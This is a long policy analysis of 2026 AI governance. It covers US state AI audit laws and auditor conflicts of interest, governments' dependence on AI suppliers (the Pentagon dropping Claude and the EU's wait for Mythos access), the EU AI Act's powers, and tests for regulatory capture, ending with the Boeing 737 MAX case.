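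Anthropic may have had more influence on a later order from Newsom. Six days after Dario Amodei called for evaluators embedded in AI companies, Newsom ordered state officials to consult experts on several ideas, including that one, and to report by 16 November. The timing and the close match in details suggest that Amodei's proposal influenced the order. But Newsom asked only for advice, and that summer's AI security incidents gave him other reasons to want closer supervision.

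### What the three laws require

Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to have their compliance audited every year from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it publicly. It requires more of them than California's SB 813, which lets them refuse an audit.

The table's information on SB 813 comes from the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and its information on AB 1405 comes from Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. For SB 315, the table uses the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of the version that the Illinois legislature passed.

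| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes, if it builds large models and has annual revenue above $500 million |
| Auditor's qualifications | Must show expertise to earn an optional state credential | Must register and describe its certifications and procedures | Must follow generally accepted auditing standards |
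| Payment | The audited company may pay market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result | No financial interest likely to impair objectivity | The developer hires the auditor |
| Other conflicts | The company must not control the auditor's conclusions | No review of the auditor's own earlier work, and a 12-month wait for staff who were responsible for the same matters at the company | The auditor must disclose conflicts and explain how it manages them |
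| Oversight | The state can suspend or withdraw the credential | The state can remove an auditor from the register | State officials can read the reports, and the public gets a summary |

AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors starting in 2029, although Newsom has ordered officials to open the register in 2027. AB 1405 covers audits of compliance with state law, so it may not apply when a company hires someone to examine a model for other reasons.

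Little remains of the original protection from lawsuits. SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm. Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. Courts could probably do that without SB 813, as the Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025.

California legislators do not object to compulsory audits in principle. The day after Newsom signed SB 813, he signed another bill that requires child safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. An early draft of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI would also have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but legislators removed that requirement. Business groups had opposed a different audit bill on the grounds that the AI auditing profession barely existed and had no agreed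 standards. The two 2026 laws partly address that objection, making it harder to use against future proposals for compulsory audits.

### When a company picks its own auditor

Bauer-Kahan said that the industry should not "simply grade its own homework", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under all three laws, though, a company can still choose its own auditor.

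An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits decides whether to hire it again. In 2025, Senate staff criticising SB 813 warned that private certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. The problem is worse when there are few clients. An ordinary accounting firm can lose one without serious harm, but a firm that specialises in frontier models may have only five or six.

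SB 813 prevents the crudest abuse, paying auditors a bonus for a clean report, but it does not prevent a company from changing auditors. An auditor that earns $3 million a year from one developer, for example, would still be paid this year if it wrote a harsh report, but it might lose that income every year after.

AB 1405 does the most to limit auditors' other conflicts of interest. An auditor that owns shares in the company it audits would probably fail AB 1405's test, and a firm that designed a company's safety controls could not then audit them. Anyone who sells these audits must register, so an auditor that loses its registration can no longer sell them. The weakness is that California developers can avoid these rules by having no audit.

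Illinois removes that option, but its law mostly requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest rather than avoid them. The law's main protection is that state officials can read the audit reports. An auditor that overlooks an obvious problem risks embarrassment, or worse, if the attorney general's staff notice it. But the staff would need enough expertise to do so, and a missed problem might become visible only after an accident.

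A law that combined the Illinois duty with California's rules on auditors would be considerably better than either, but the developer would still decide whether to renew the auditor's contract. To fix that, somebody else has to choose the auditor or control the money. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any single developer. Pooling helps only if the developers do not jointly run the pool. None of the three laws includes such funding, and neither does the draft federal bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That bill would license auditors and send their results to the government's testing institute, but developers would still hire the auditors.

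### Do large developers want rules that hurt cheaper rivals?

Critics suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic support regulation because they can afford to comply and their competitors cannot. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accepts that many people in the industry sincerely worry about safety. But he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable, and he warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". The article cites a Mozilla estimate that open models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones.

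These audit laws would be a poor way for large developers to burden their rivals, although that motive is plausible. SB 813 and AB 1405 do not force any developer to buy an audit. The Illinois law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, which should cover most start-ups and university groups. OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported the law, are well above that threshold and would have to pay for audits, while many cheaper rivals would not.

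The Illinois audits could still favour the largest companies. Nobody yet knows what they will cost, but the cost probably will not rise in line with revenue. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.004% of the revenue of one with $50 billion. Even 0.4% is unlikely to ruin the smaller company, although the staff time needed to prepare for an audit would add to the cost.

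The other effect could be on smaller companies that the laws exempt. Mondaq already advises investors to ask whether an AI company has had an audit, and to look more closely if it has not. If customers start to do the same, a start-up may have to pay for an audit that no law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic could then gain from a voluntary system, especially if their engineers help to write the standards. Under SB 813, the state's working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The bill reserves no places for small companies, although officials may consult start-ups.

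The suspicion fits the developers' campaign against Chinese competitors much better. OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and both companies have warned officials about powerful Chinese open models. Chip restrictions could directly hold back cheaper rivals and would do OpenAI little harm. The security concerns may also be real, but a company's support for a rule is weaker evidence of sincerity when the burden falls on its competitors.

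## When a government cannot easily replace its supplier

A company that is hard for a government to replace can demand more than a company with close competitors can. It may ask for a higher price, or for a contract term such as Anthropic's two limits on military use. How much the government concedes depends on what it would lose by leaving the company, which a short formula can estimate.

### The most a customer will concede

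Suppose an agency gets V a year in value from its current supplier's model, after paying for it, and would get A a year from the best alternative. Switching would have a one-time cost of S, mostly for rebuilding software and retraining staff, which the agency spreads over T years.

If the agency stays and accepts a demand that costs it c a year, it keeps V − c. If it leaves, it gets A − S/T. So it will accept any demand that costs up to:

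V − A + S/T

Suppose a supplier's model is worth $100 million a year to an agency, the best alternative is worth $80 million a year, and switching would cost $60 million, spread over three years. The agency will make concessions worth up to $40 million a year before it leaves. Half of that amount comes from the supplier's better model and half from the yearly cost of switching.

If the agency has already installed a second supplier's model and adapted it to its work, the alternative is worth more (A = 90) and switching costs less (S = 15), so the agency will concede at most 10 + 5 = 15.

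T is the hardest number to estimate because frontier models overtake each other often. An agency that expects to switch again within a year has T = 1, which raises the limit in the first example to 80. Rapid progress can also help the agency, because a rival that catches up raises A.

The formula assumes that the replacement works from the day the agency leaves its old supplier. On a classified network, security officials must first approve the new model. If approval takes a year and the old supplier withdraws at once, the agency also loses the 80 it would have got from the replacement that year. If the old supplier has to keep serving the agency on the old terms until then, the agency gets 100 that year instead of 80, which makes leaving easier.

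| Situation | Most the agency would concede each year |
|---|---|
| One supplier, replacement ready at once | 40 |
| Second supplier already installed | 15 |
| One supplier, which withdraws a year before the replacement is ready | About 67 |
| One supplier, which keeps serving during that year | About 33 |

Staff skills are easy to leave out of S because no one bills for them. Staff learn what one model does well and how to phrase requests to it, so they work more slowly for a while after switching to another.

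The formula also covers only one side of the negotiation. A supplier that needs the customer's money will make concessions of its own, so the result is an upper limit on what the supplier can demand, not a prediction of what it will get. A government can also threaten a supplier with losses outside the contract, as the Pentagon did when it tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. And a large buyer may refuse a demand it could otherwise accept, because agreeing would lead its other suppliers to ask for the same thing.

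### What leaving Claude cost the Pentagon

When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic in February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. xAI had recently agreed to supply Grok for classified work, but sources doubted that Grok was an equivalent replacement.

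The Pentagon's memo of 6 March, which set the 180-day deadline, applied even to systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, for critical work with "no viable alternative".

Two weeks later, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times, described the early disruption. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the AI agents they had set up to sift through data. Palantir, a defence software company, had used Claude Code to build prompts and workflows for Maven, the military's main platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Palantir would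 have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software.

Some people deliberately delayed the switch. A Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate tasks. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors were deciding whether to move fully to a competitor or to remove Claude in a way that made it easy to restore. Delays after an announced ban are therefore an imperfect measure of how hard it is to switch suppliers, since part of the delay came from people who hoped they would not have to switch.

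Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon took less time than that. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to Vincent. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The announcement came 220 days after Trump's order and about a month past the deadline in the memo.

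It is unclear whether Maven, the most important system, had stopped using Claude. Michael said Maven had moved to other models "months ago". Several of the BBC's sources said Claude was part of Maven, and some said the department had used Claude as recently as the week before its statement, including in operations against Iran. Michael had an interest in making the change look easy, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Either way, the department needed more than seven months to replace Claude, with a direct order, a war to fight and other suppliers ready to sell.

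Michael also claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. If that is true, A was close to V, or above it, by September. One official who spoke to Vincent seemed to disagree, saying that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But an agency can make its alternatives worse by installing them badly, and the official blamed the Pentagon's AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email.

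This dependence did not protect Anthropic's limits on military use. The company never threatened to cut the Pentagon off, and Amodei promised a smooth transition. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during the phase-out, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*, and Hegseth announced that the company would keep serving the military for up to six months. The Pentagon could therefore refuse Anthropic's terms without losing Claude in the first week of a war. It could also continue to exclude the company, since a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, as Reuters reported.

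### A dollar now and a bill later

Governments had trouble leaving software suppliers long before frontier AI. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined restrictive software licences at six agencies. Officials at five of them said the licences had raised their cloud computing costs or limited their choice of provider. These are officials' accounts rather than measured costs, but they show that a supplier can use licence terms alone to make leaving expensive, even if its product is no better than a rival's.

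In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1. Google then offered its own for less than 50 cents. At these prices, an agency's spending does not show how much it depends on the company. An agency that has not yet adopted a model has nothing to switch away from, but after a year of building its work around one, it might face the switching cost (S) of 60 in the example. The company could then raise the price by up to 40 a year before losing the customer.

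The offers could also make suppliers easier to replace. Because several companies made them at about the same time, an agency could try two or three models for almost nothing and keep a second one in regular use. The risk of dependence arises when an agency builds its systems around one model. Agencies could reduce that risk by agreeing on a maximum renewal price before they adopt the model, while they can still easily turn it down.

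A government can remove a product from its purchasing lists far more quickly than its agencies can stop using it. MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI* reports that the General Services Administration moved at once to drop Claude from its AI service and its purchasing schedule, but that it was unclear how long agencies would need to remove it.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

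The Pentagon could at least choose between companies in its own country. The European Union mostly relies on American companies for frontier models, and in 2026 it spent months asking for a model that American and British bodies already had.

When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing in April, the British government was the only body outside the United States known to have access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Amodei had said he wanted to offer the model to America's allies. European Commission officials went to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 1 June the Commission confirmed "several productive meetings", according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*.

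ENISA told the Financial Times that the conditions of the offer were still under discussion. People familiar with the talks said that one question was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. Searching software with Mythos produces a list of ways to break into it, and the EU had good reason not to want a foreign company to see that list.

ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a long dispute over the type and scope of access, which the American export controls made worse. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" and Anthropic declined to comment, so neither explained who had conceded. Like AISI, ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

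The delay mattered less because ENISA had another supplier. The agency already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models and was testing GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Having an alternative made it easier for the EU to hold out for better terms.

An agency whose model is even one version behind can badly underestimate what attackers might soon be able to do. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI released the two models about eight weeks apart.

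ENISA rated the cyber threat to the EU as "substantial" for the two years to July 2026, but it was still evaluating the effect of AI and had not yet included it, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). ENISA also surveyed European companies that run IT systems for others and found that 45% took more than three months to install critical fixes on critical systems. Earlier access to Mythos might have helped a little, but it would not have fixed this delay, and a model that finds more flaws is of limited use to a company already months behind on the known ones.

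### When Washington is the one who withdraws

The June export order showed that foreign users can lose a model quickly and may wait a long time to get it back. Approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 first. Even after the US government eased the controls, foreign institutions did not know whether they would get the model, according to Business Standard.

In Europe, the order revived a debate about an American "kill switch". The risk is real, because a European hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it on a Friday evening over a dispute that involved neither the hospital nor its government. The phrase "kill switch" suggests a deliberate attack on Europe, but there is no evidence of one, since the order also cut off American customers.

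Buying from a second American company gives little protection against an order from Washington. The White House also got OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 that month, so a European agency with contracts at both companies might have been unable to use the newest model from either. Against this risk, the alternative in the formula is the best model outside American control, which may be much worse than the best rival model. The American government then has the bargaining power, even if the companies want to keep serving the customer.

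Losing a supplier will matter more as governments use AI for more urgent work. The Commission's IT department is planning human-supervised automatic defences against high-risk cyberattacks, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). If those defences ever depend on an American model, an order like the one in June could disable them during an attack.

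### What the AI Act can reach

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU has a legal right to examine models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and request access to do so (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

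The AI Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets:

- Questions about safety and security, including independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The recipients included makers of some of the most advanced models.
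- Questions about training data and copyright, for more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries or taken part in informal talks.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of 30 companies to safety measures. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right, so fewer than 30 companies may have faced safety questions.

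On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to the AI Office's requests for information. It had not named the companies, and a request does not imply that a company broke the law. Some older models have extra time to comply. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Mätzler, who represents developers before the office, thinks the requests show that it now expects developers to have their documents ready.

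By early December, the visible results were mostly questions and preparations. That is a normal pace for a regulator in its first four months, but developers were releasing new models every few weeks. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. The office has hired a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to build cyber tests and carry out assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The consortium also includes the consultancy Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory. This gets the office expertise quickly but makes it depend on contractors for part of the work, although testers are easier to replace than the only company that has a particular model.

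ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about five weeks after the new powers under the AI Act began, but the act may not have been the direct cause. BDM attributes the access to Article 55, but that article sets out developers' duties, and Mondaq places the power to evaluate models in Article 92. Anthropic also made its offer in May, before the powers applied. The act could still have helped indirectly, because Anthropic knew the powers were coming and may have wanted good relations with its future regulator. The Commission attributed the access to talks between the two sides.

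The act's main weakness here is that it works by controlling what companies may sell in Europe. That is enough to keep a product out. On 2 December, for example, the EU began banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The act is much less useful when the EU wants a model that a company does not offer there. The Commission can tell Anthropic to answer questions about a model on the European market, but it probably cannot make Anthropic supply Mythos 5.1 to ENISA.

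The EU's best leverage is its market of 450 million people, which few companies would willingly give up. But blocking a model would also take it away from European businesses, so developers may doubt that the Commission would do it over a disagreement about one agency's access.

### What each remedy is worth

In the first example, having a second supplier reduced the largest concession the agency would make from 40 to 15. If the agency expects its supplier to demand as much as it can, it should be willing to pay up to 25 a year to keep the second model in use. The Pentagon has reached a similar conclusion. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind.

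An agency that keeps a second supplier has to pay for two security approvals and two sets of training. It also has to give the second supplier real work, since a backup that nobody has used for a year will not be ready when it is needed. Having several suppliers does not help when they share a problem, such as an order from their government or models that all refuse a certain task.

**Portable systems** make it easier to switch suppliers. An agency can keep its data, instructions and automated workflows in formats that work with any model, and write its own tests of whether a new model does the job. Palantir would presumably have had less to rebuild if Maven's workflows had been less tied to Claude Code. The drawback is that programmers must sometimes avoid a supplier's best features. Portability is also never complete, because instructions that work well with one model may work poorly with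 another. An agency could find out how portable its systems are by running them on a backup model for a week each year.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he wants competition rules and legal requirements that AI products work with one another. Such laws would spare each agency from negotiating alone, but they would not address skills or security approval.

Open-weight models give the strongest protection against a supplier withdrawing access. An agency that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer or a foreign government decides. It can also adapt the model to its own work, often at a lower cost than a subscription. A model four months behind the best is good enough for summarising documents or answering routine letters, but not for judging what attackers can do with the newest models, as the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6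 Astra shows.

The agency also takes on work that the supplier of a closed model would do, such as running the computers, fixing faults and checking safety. Other people can remove an open model's safeguards and publish the result, so the agency needs to know which version it has downloaded. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and some governments will not accept them for sensitive work.

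Europe has its own supplier, the French developer Mistral. ECO reports that ENISA has been testing how well Mistral's models find, fix and exploit software flaws. The results would help the EU judge how much it would lose without American models. Mistral recently raised €3 billion, a European record for a technology company. Anthropic raised more than twenty times as much when it listed its shares, so Mistral is more likely to remain a good fallback than to replace the leading developers.

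Public computing is most expensive when the aim is to train a frontier model, and running a finished model costs far less. A government that wants protection in case its supplier withdraws would do better to buy enough computers to run an open model for its essential services than to try to compete with OpenAI. Those computers would still probably contain American chips, but installed chips are harder to take away than an online service.

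**Guaranteed continuity** may be the cheapest remedy for a government that buys from companies in its own country. A contract can require the supplier to continue service at the same price and terms for a year after either side ends the agreement. In the example where approving a replacement takes a year, this halves the maximum the agency would concede, from about 67 to about 33. An agency with a model installed on its own machines can also ask for the right to keep using that version. The supplier will want payment for this, and the version will become outdated, but the agency will have time to choose a replacement.

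Such a clause gives a foreign customer less protection, because a contract does not override an export order. The EU or Britain would also need a promise from the American government, for example to give notice of any new restriction and to exempt hospitals, power grids and public testers. That promise would be easy to ask for, but only as reliable as the administration that gave it, as British testers' sudden loss of access in September suggests.

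## How to tell capture from persuasion

Officials who depend on a company have to listen to it, and the company is often right. Its influence is capture only if it moves policy away from the public interest and towards the company's own. Scholars have described for more than fifty years how an industry might do this, but they have found it much harder to prove that one did.

### How an industry might capture its regulator

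The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it and benefits most from it. Only a state can tax people and forbid things, so companies try to get it to use those powers for their benefit. Stigler wrote that they ask for subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and price controls. He thought a powerful industry would usually prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that want a share.

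One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. States where rail journeys were short, so that trucks were a bigger threat, tended to set lower limits. But states with good roads tended to set higher ones, as a government that cared only about its roads would. The most telling rule was in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the rule is hard to explain except as protection for the railways.

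Critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of this kind of capture when they say the companies want rules that keep out cheaper rivals. Capture by other groups may be a greater risk. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose work AI threatens, including teachers, lawyers and the health care industry.

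A company might also get its way by sending officials more information than they can process. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and administrative law doesn't limit their volume, so participants have a reason to send too much. In a shorter version of the article, Wagner (2011) adds that the agency's decisions then become hard for anyone but well-informed insiders to understand.

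Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs that businesses were swamping officials with research on federal AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and used AI models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited. They found instead that businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law.

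Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. Companies can also reach officials privately. The White House, for example, showed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a draft of its framework for testing frontier models, but did not put the framework out for public comment. A company with that access does not need to overwhelm officials with citations to influence them. Counting citations also misses a company's unpublished test results, which may impress officials more than any journal article.

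Officials can also come to see the world as an industry does, without anyone bribing or overwhelming them. The law professor James Kwak used this idea in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* to help explain why American regulators went along with financial deregulation before the crash of 2008. In ProMarket's summary of his argument, regulators tend to favour people they see as belonging to their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. The idea is plausible but very hard to test. Kwak concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions always have more causes than it would take to produce them.

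### What AI policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how companies influence American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, speaking to one current and one former congressional staffer, researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with people at European organisations. The team did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

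The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time. Two other researchers then classified the answers independently.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies publish their own safety policies, which become the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
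| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing that universities cannot afford |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data and publicise helpful uses of AI |
| Status | 7 | Officials want to be close to admired chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm promises money to like-minded candidates |
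| Information overload | 1 | Many companies comment on a draft federal guide to AI risks |

Flooding officials with information, which Wagner describes, ranks last, while withholding information ranks near the top. AI companies seem to withhold information from officials more often than they overwhelm them with it.

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that capture might lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

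The ranking shows how many interviews each channel came up in, but doesn't measure how much policy changed as a result. The sample was small and partly chosen for convenience, and the list may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the AI industry's large campaign spending in the 2026 election, so donations would probably rank higher today.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms and calls the situation an emergency. The two most common kinds are efforts to shape how people think and talk about AI, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Neither is enough to show capture, because a company can argue that regulation stifles innovation without convincing anybody, and can break a copyright law without changing it. Each instance would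 also need to be linked to a policy that changed.

### What a charge of capture has to show

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that people diagnose capture far too readily, and gives the example of a letter from 1892. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Later writers repeatedly cited the letter as proof that the railways had captured the commission, but it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

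Carpenter and Moss want three things from anyone who alleges capture:

1. A statement of the public interest, specific enough for someone else to show that it is wrong.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry intended the change and worked for it, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Under this standard, showing that a company had a motive or gained from the policy is not enough, since almost every policy benefits somebody. They admit that the standard is so demanding that it will miss some real cases. They think the best American candidate for capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, according to Stigler, had not allowed any new major airline to start up since 1938. Even there, they say, proof that the airlines caused the policy remains elusive.

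They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, an industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. In strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or start again. They call it corrosive capture when an industry gets rules weakened or removed, and this is the kind that most of the experts feared for AI.

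### The test applied to voluntary oversight

The federal government relies on developers to take part voluntarily in testing, audits and most incident reporting. A good use of the test is to ask whether industry brought this about.

One reasonable view of the public interest is that someone the developer did not choose should be able to test the most dangerous models before release. Evidence that voluntary tests find the same dangers sooner, or that compulsory tests mostly delay tools that network defenders need, could show that this view is wrong. Many people would start from a different view of the public interest. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation, including innovation, fairness and economic security.

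It is hard to show that policy moved away from this standard, because it has moved in both directions. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which clearly moved policy away from the standard. In 2026, new testing agreements, the White House accord and official advice on reporting incidents moved policy toward it. The system still falls well short of the standard, but that could be true even if nobody had pushed the government away from it.

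The evidence is thinnest on what industry caused, though some of it points towards influence. Meta and Nvidia did not want an industry-wide slowdown. Investors and executives funded a campaign for light regulation. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought that voluntary commitments had already set the agenda for regulation by early 2024. Yew and Judge argue in a 2025 paper, summarised by Tran and colleagues, that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies.

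On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly asked for binding rules and did not get them. That doesn't settle whether policy was captured either, because Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

News reports in May 2026 said the White House was considering compulsory reviews of new models, but the order Trump signed on 2 June made them voluntary. Either the reports were exaggerated or officials changed their minds. The most useful missing evidence is probably the drafts of that order and any comments on them, which the public has not seen. The charge of capture would be fairly strong for this one decision if an early draft made the reviews compulsory and a developer asked officials in its comments to drop that, but weak if no draft ever made them compulsory.

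AI companies may have captured federal oversight, but this has not been proven so far. The evidence of capture is stronger for the content of the standards, which the companies are writing themselves, than for the decision to keep oversight voluntary.

### Explanations that do not need capture

Trump's own views may be enough to explain his deregulation of AI. He won the 2024 election on a Republican platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation approved through elections fits their definition of capture less well than deregulation that an agency starts by itself. But one line in a platform is a weak mandate, and donors may have helped to put it there. Kwak had the same problem with bank regulators, and writes in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part was separating cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

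Many officials sincerely believe that strict rules would help China overtake the United States. But companies regularly tell them so, according to Wei and colleagues, so the fear may partly come from lobbying. One test is whether officials also act on it when doing so costs the companies money, and at least sometimes they do. Worries about partners with links to China reportedly contributed to the export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market in June.

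Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that she suspects a commercial motive behind the developers' warnings, because they called for a slower pace just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. She accepts that they also have real safety concerns. The calls also followed a summer of serious security incidents, so the timing fits a safety motive equally well.

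The government may also lack the expertise to do anything else. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. A testing institute with as little funding as CAISSI might not be able to run compulsory tests of every major model. But the removal of Collin Burns and the unchanged budget suggest that the government chose some of this weakness.

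The Cato Institute interprets the same record in almost the opposite way, alleging jawboning. A vague agreement like the accord could come from an industry that wanted weak rules or from an administration that wanted broad discretion.

### What officials would lose by shutting companies out

Keeping developers away from policy altogether would be the simplest way to prevent capture, but officials would then get no early warnings like the one about encryption and no tests before release. Ordinary lobbying also does some good. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

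Capture is hard to tell from persuasion because useful advice is often mixed with self-serving advice. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with people from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials with experience fighting cybercrime. They gave the committee real expertise, along with points that suited their employer.

The same staffer thought that technical experts in congressional offices, some of whom technology companies have helped to fund, sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Outsiders cannot tell whether the experts persuaded the office by explaining that a proposed rule would not work, which helps the public, or helped to capture the office by leaving out a workable rule because their sponsor would dislike it.

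Officials can more easily tell capture from persuasion if someone with equal expertise and nothing to gain has a chance to challenge the developer's advice. Advice can still persuade officials after such a challenge, but capture usually depends on the challenge never happening or on officials ignoring it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on a company's technical judgment. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration delegate part of aircraft certification, and Boeing employees did many of the checks on the agency's behalf.

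Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the system. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

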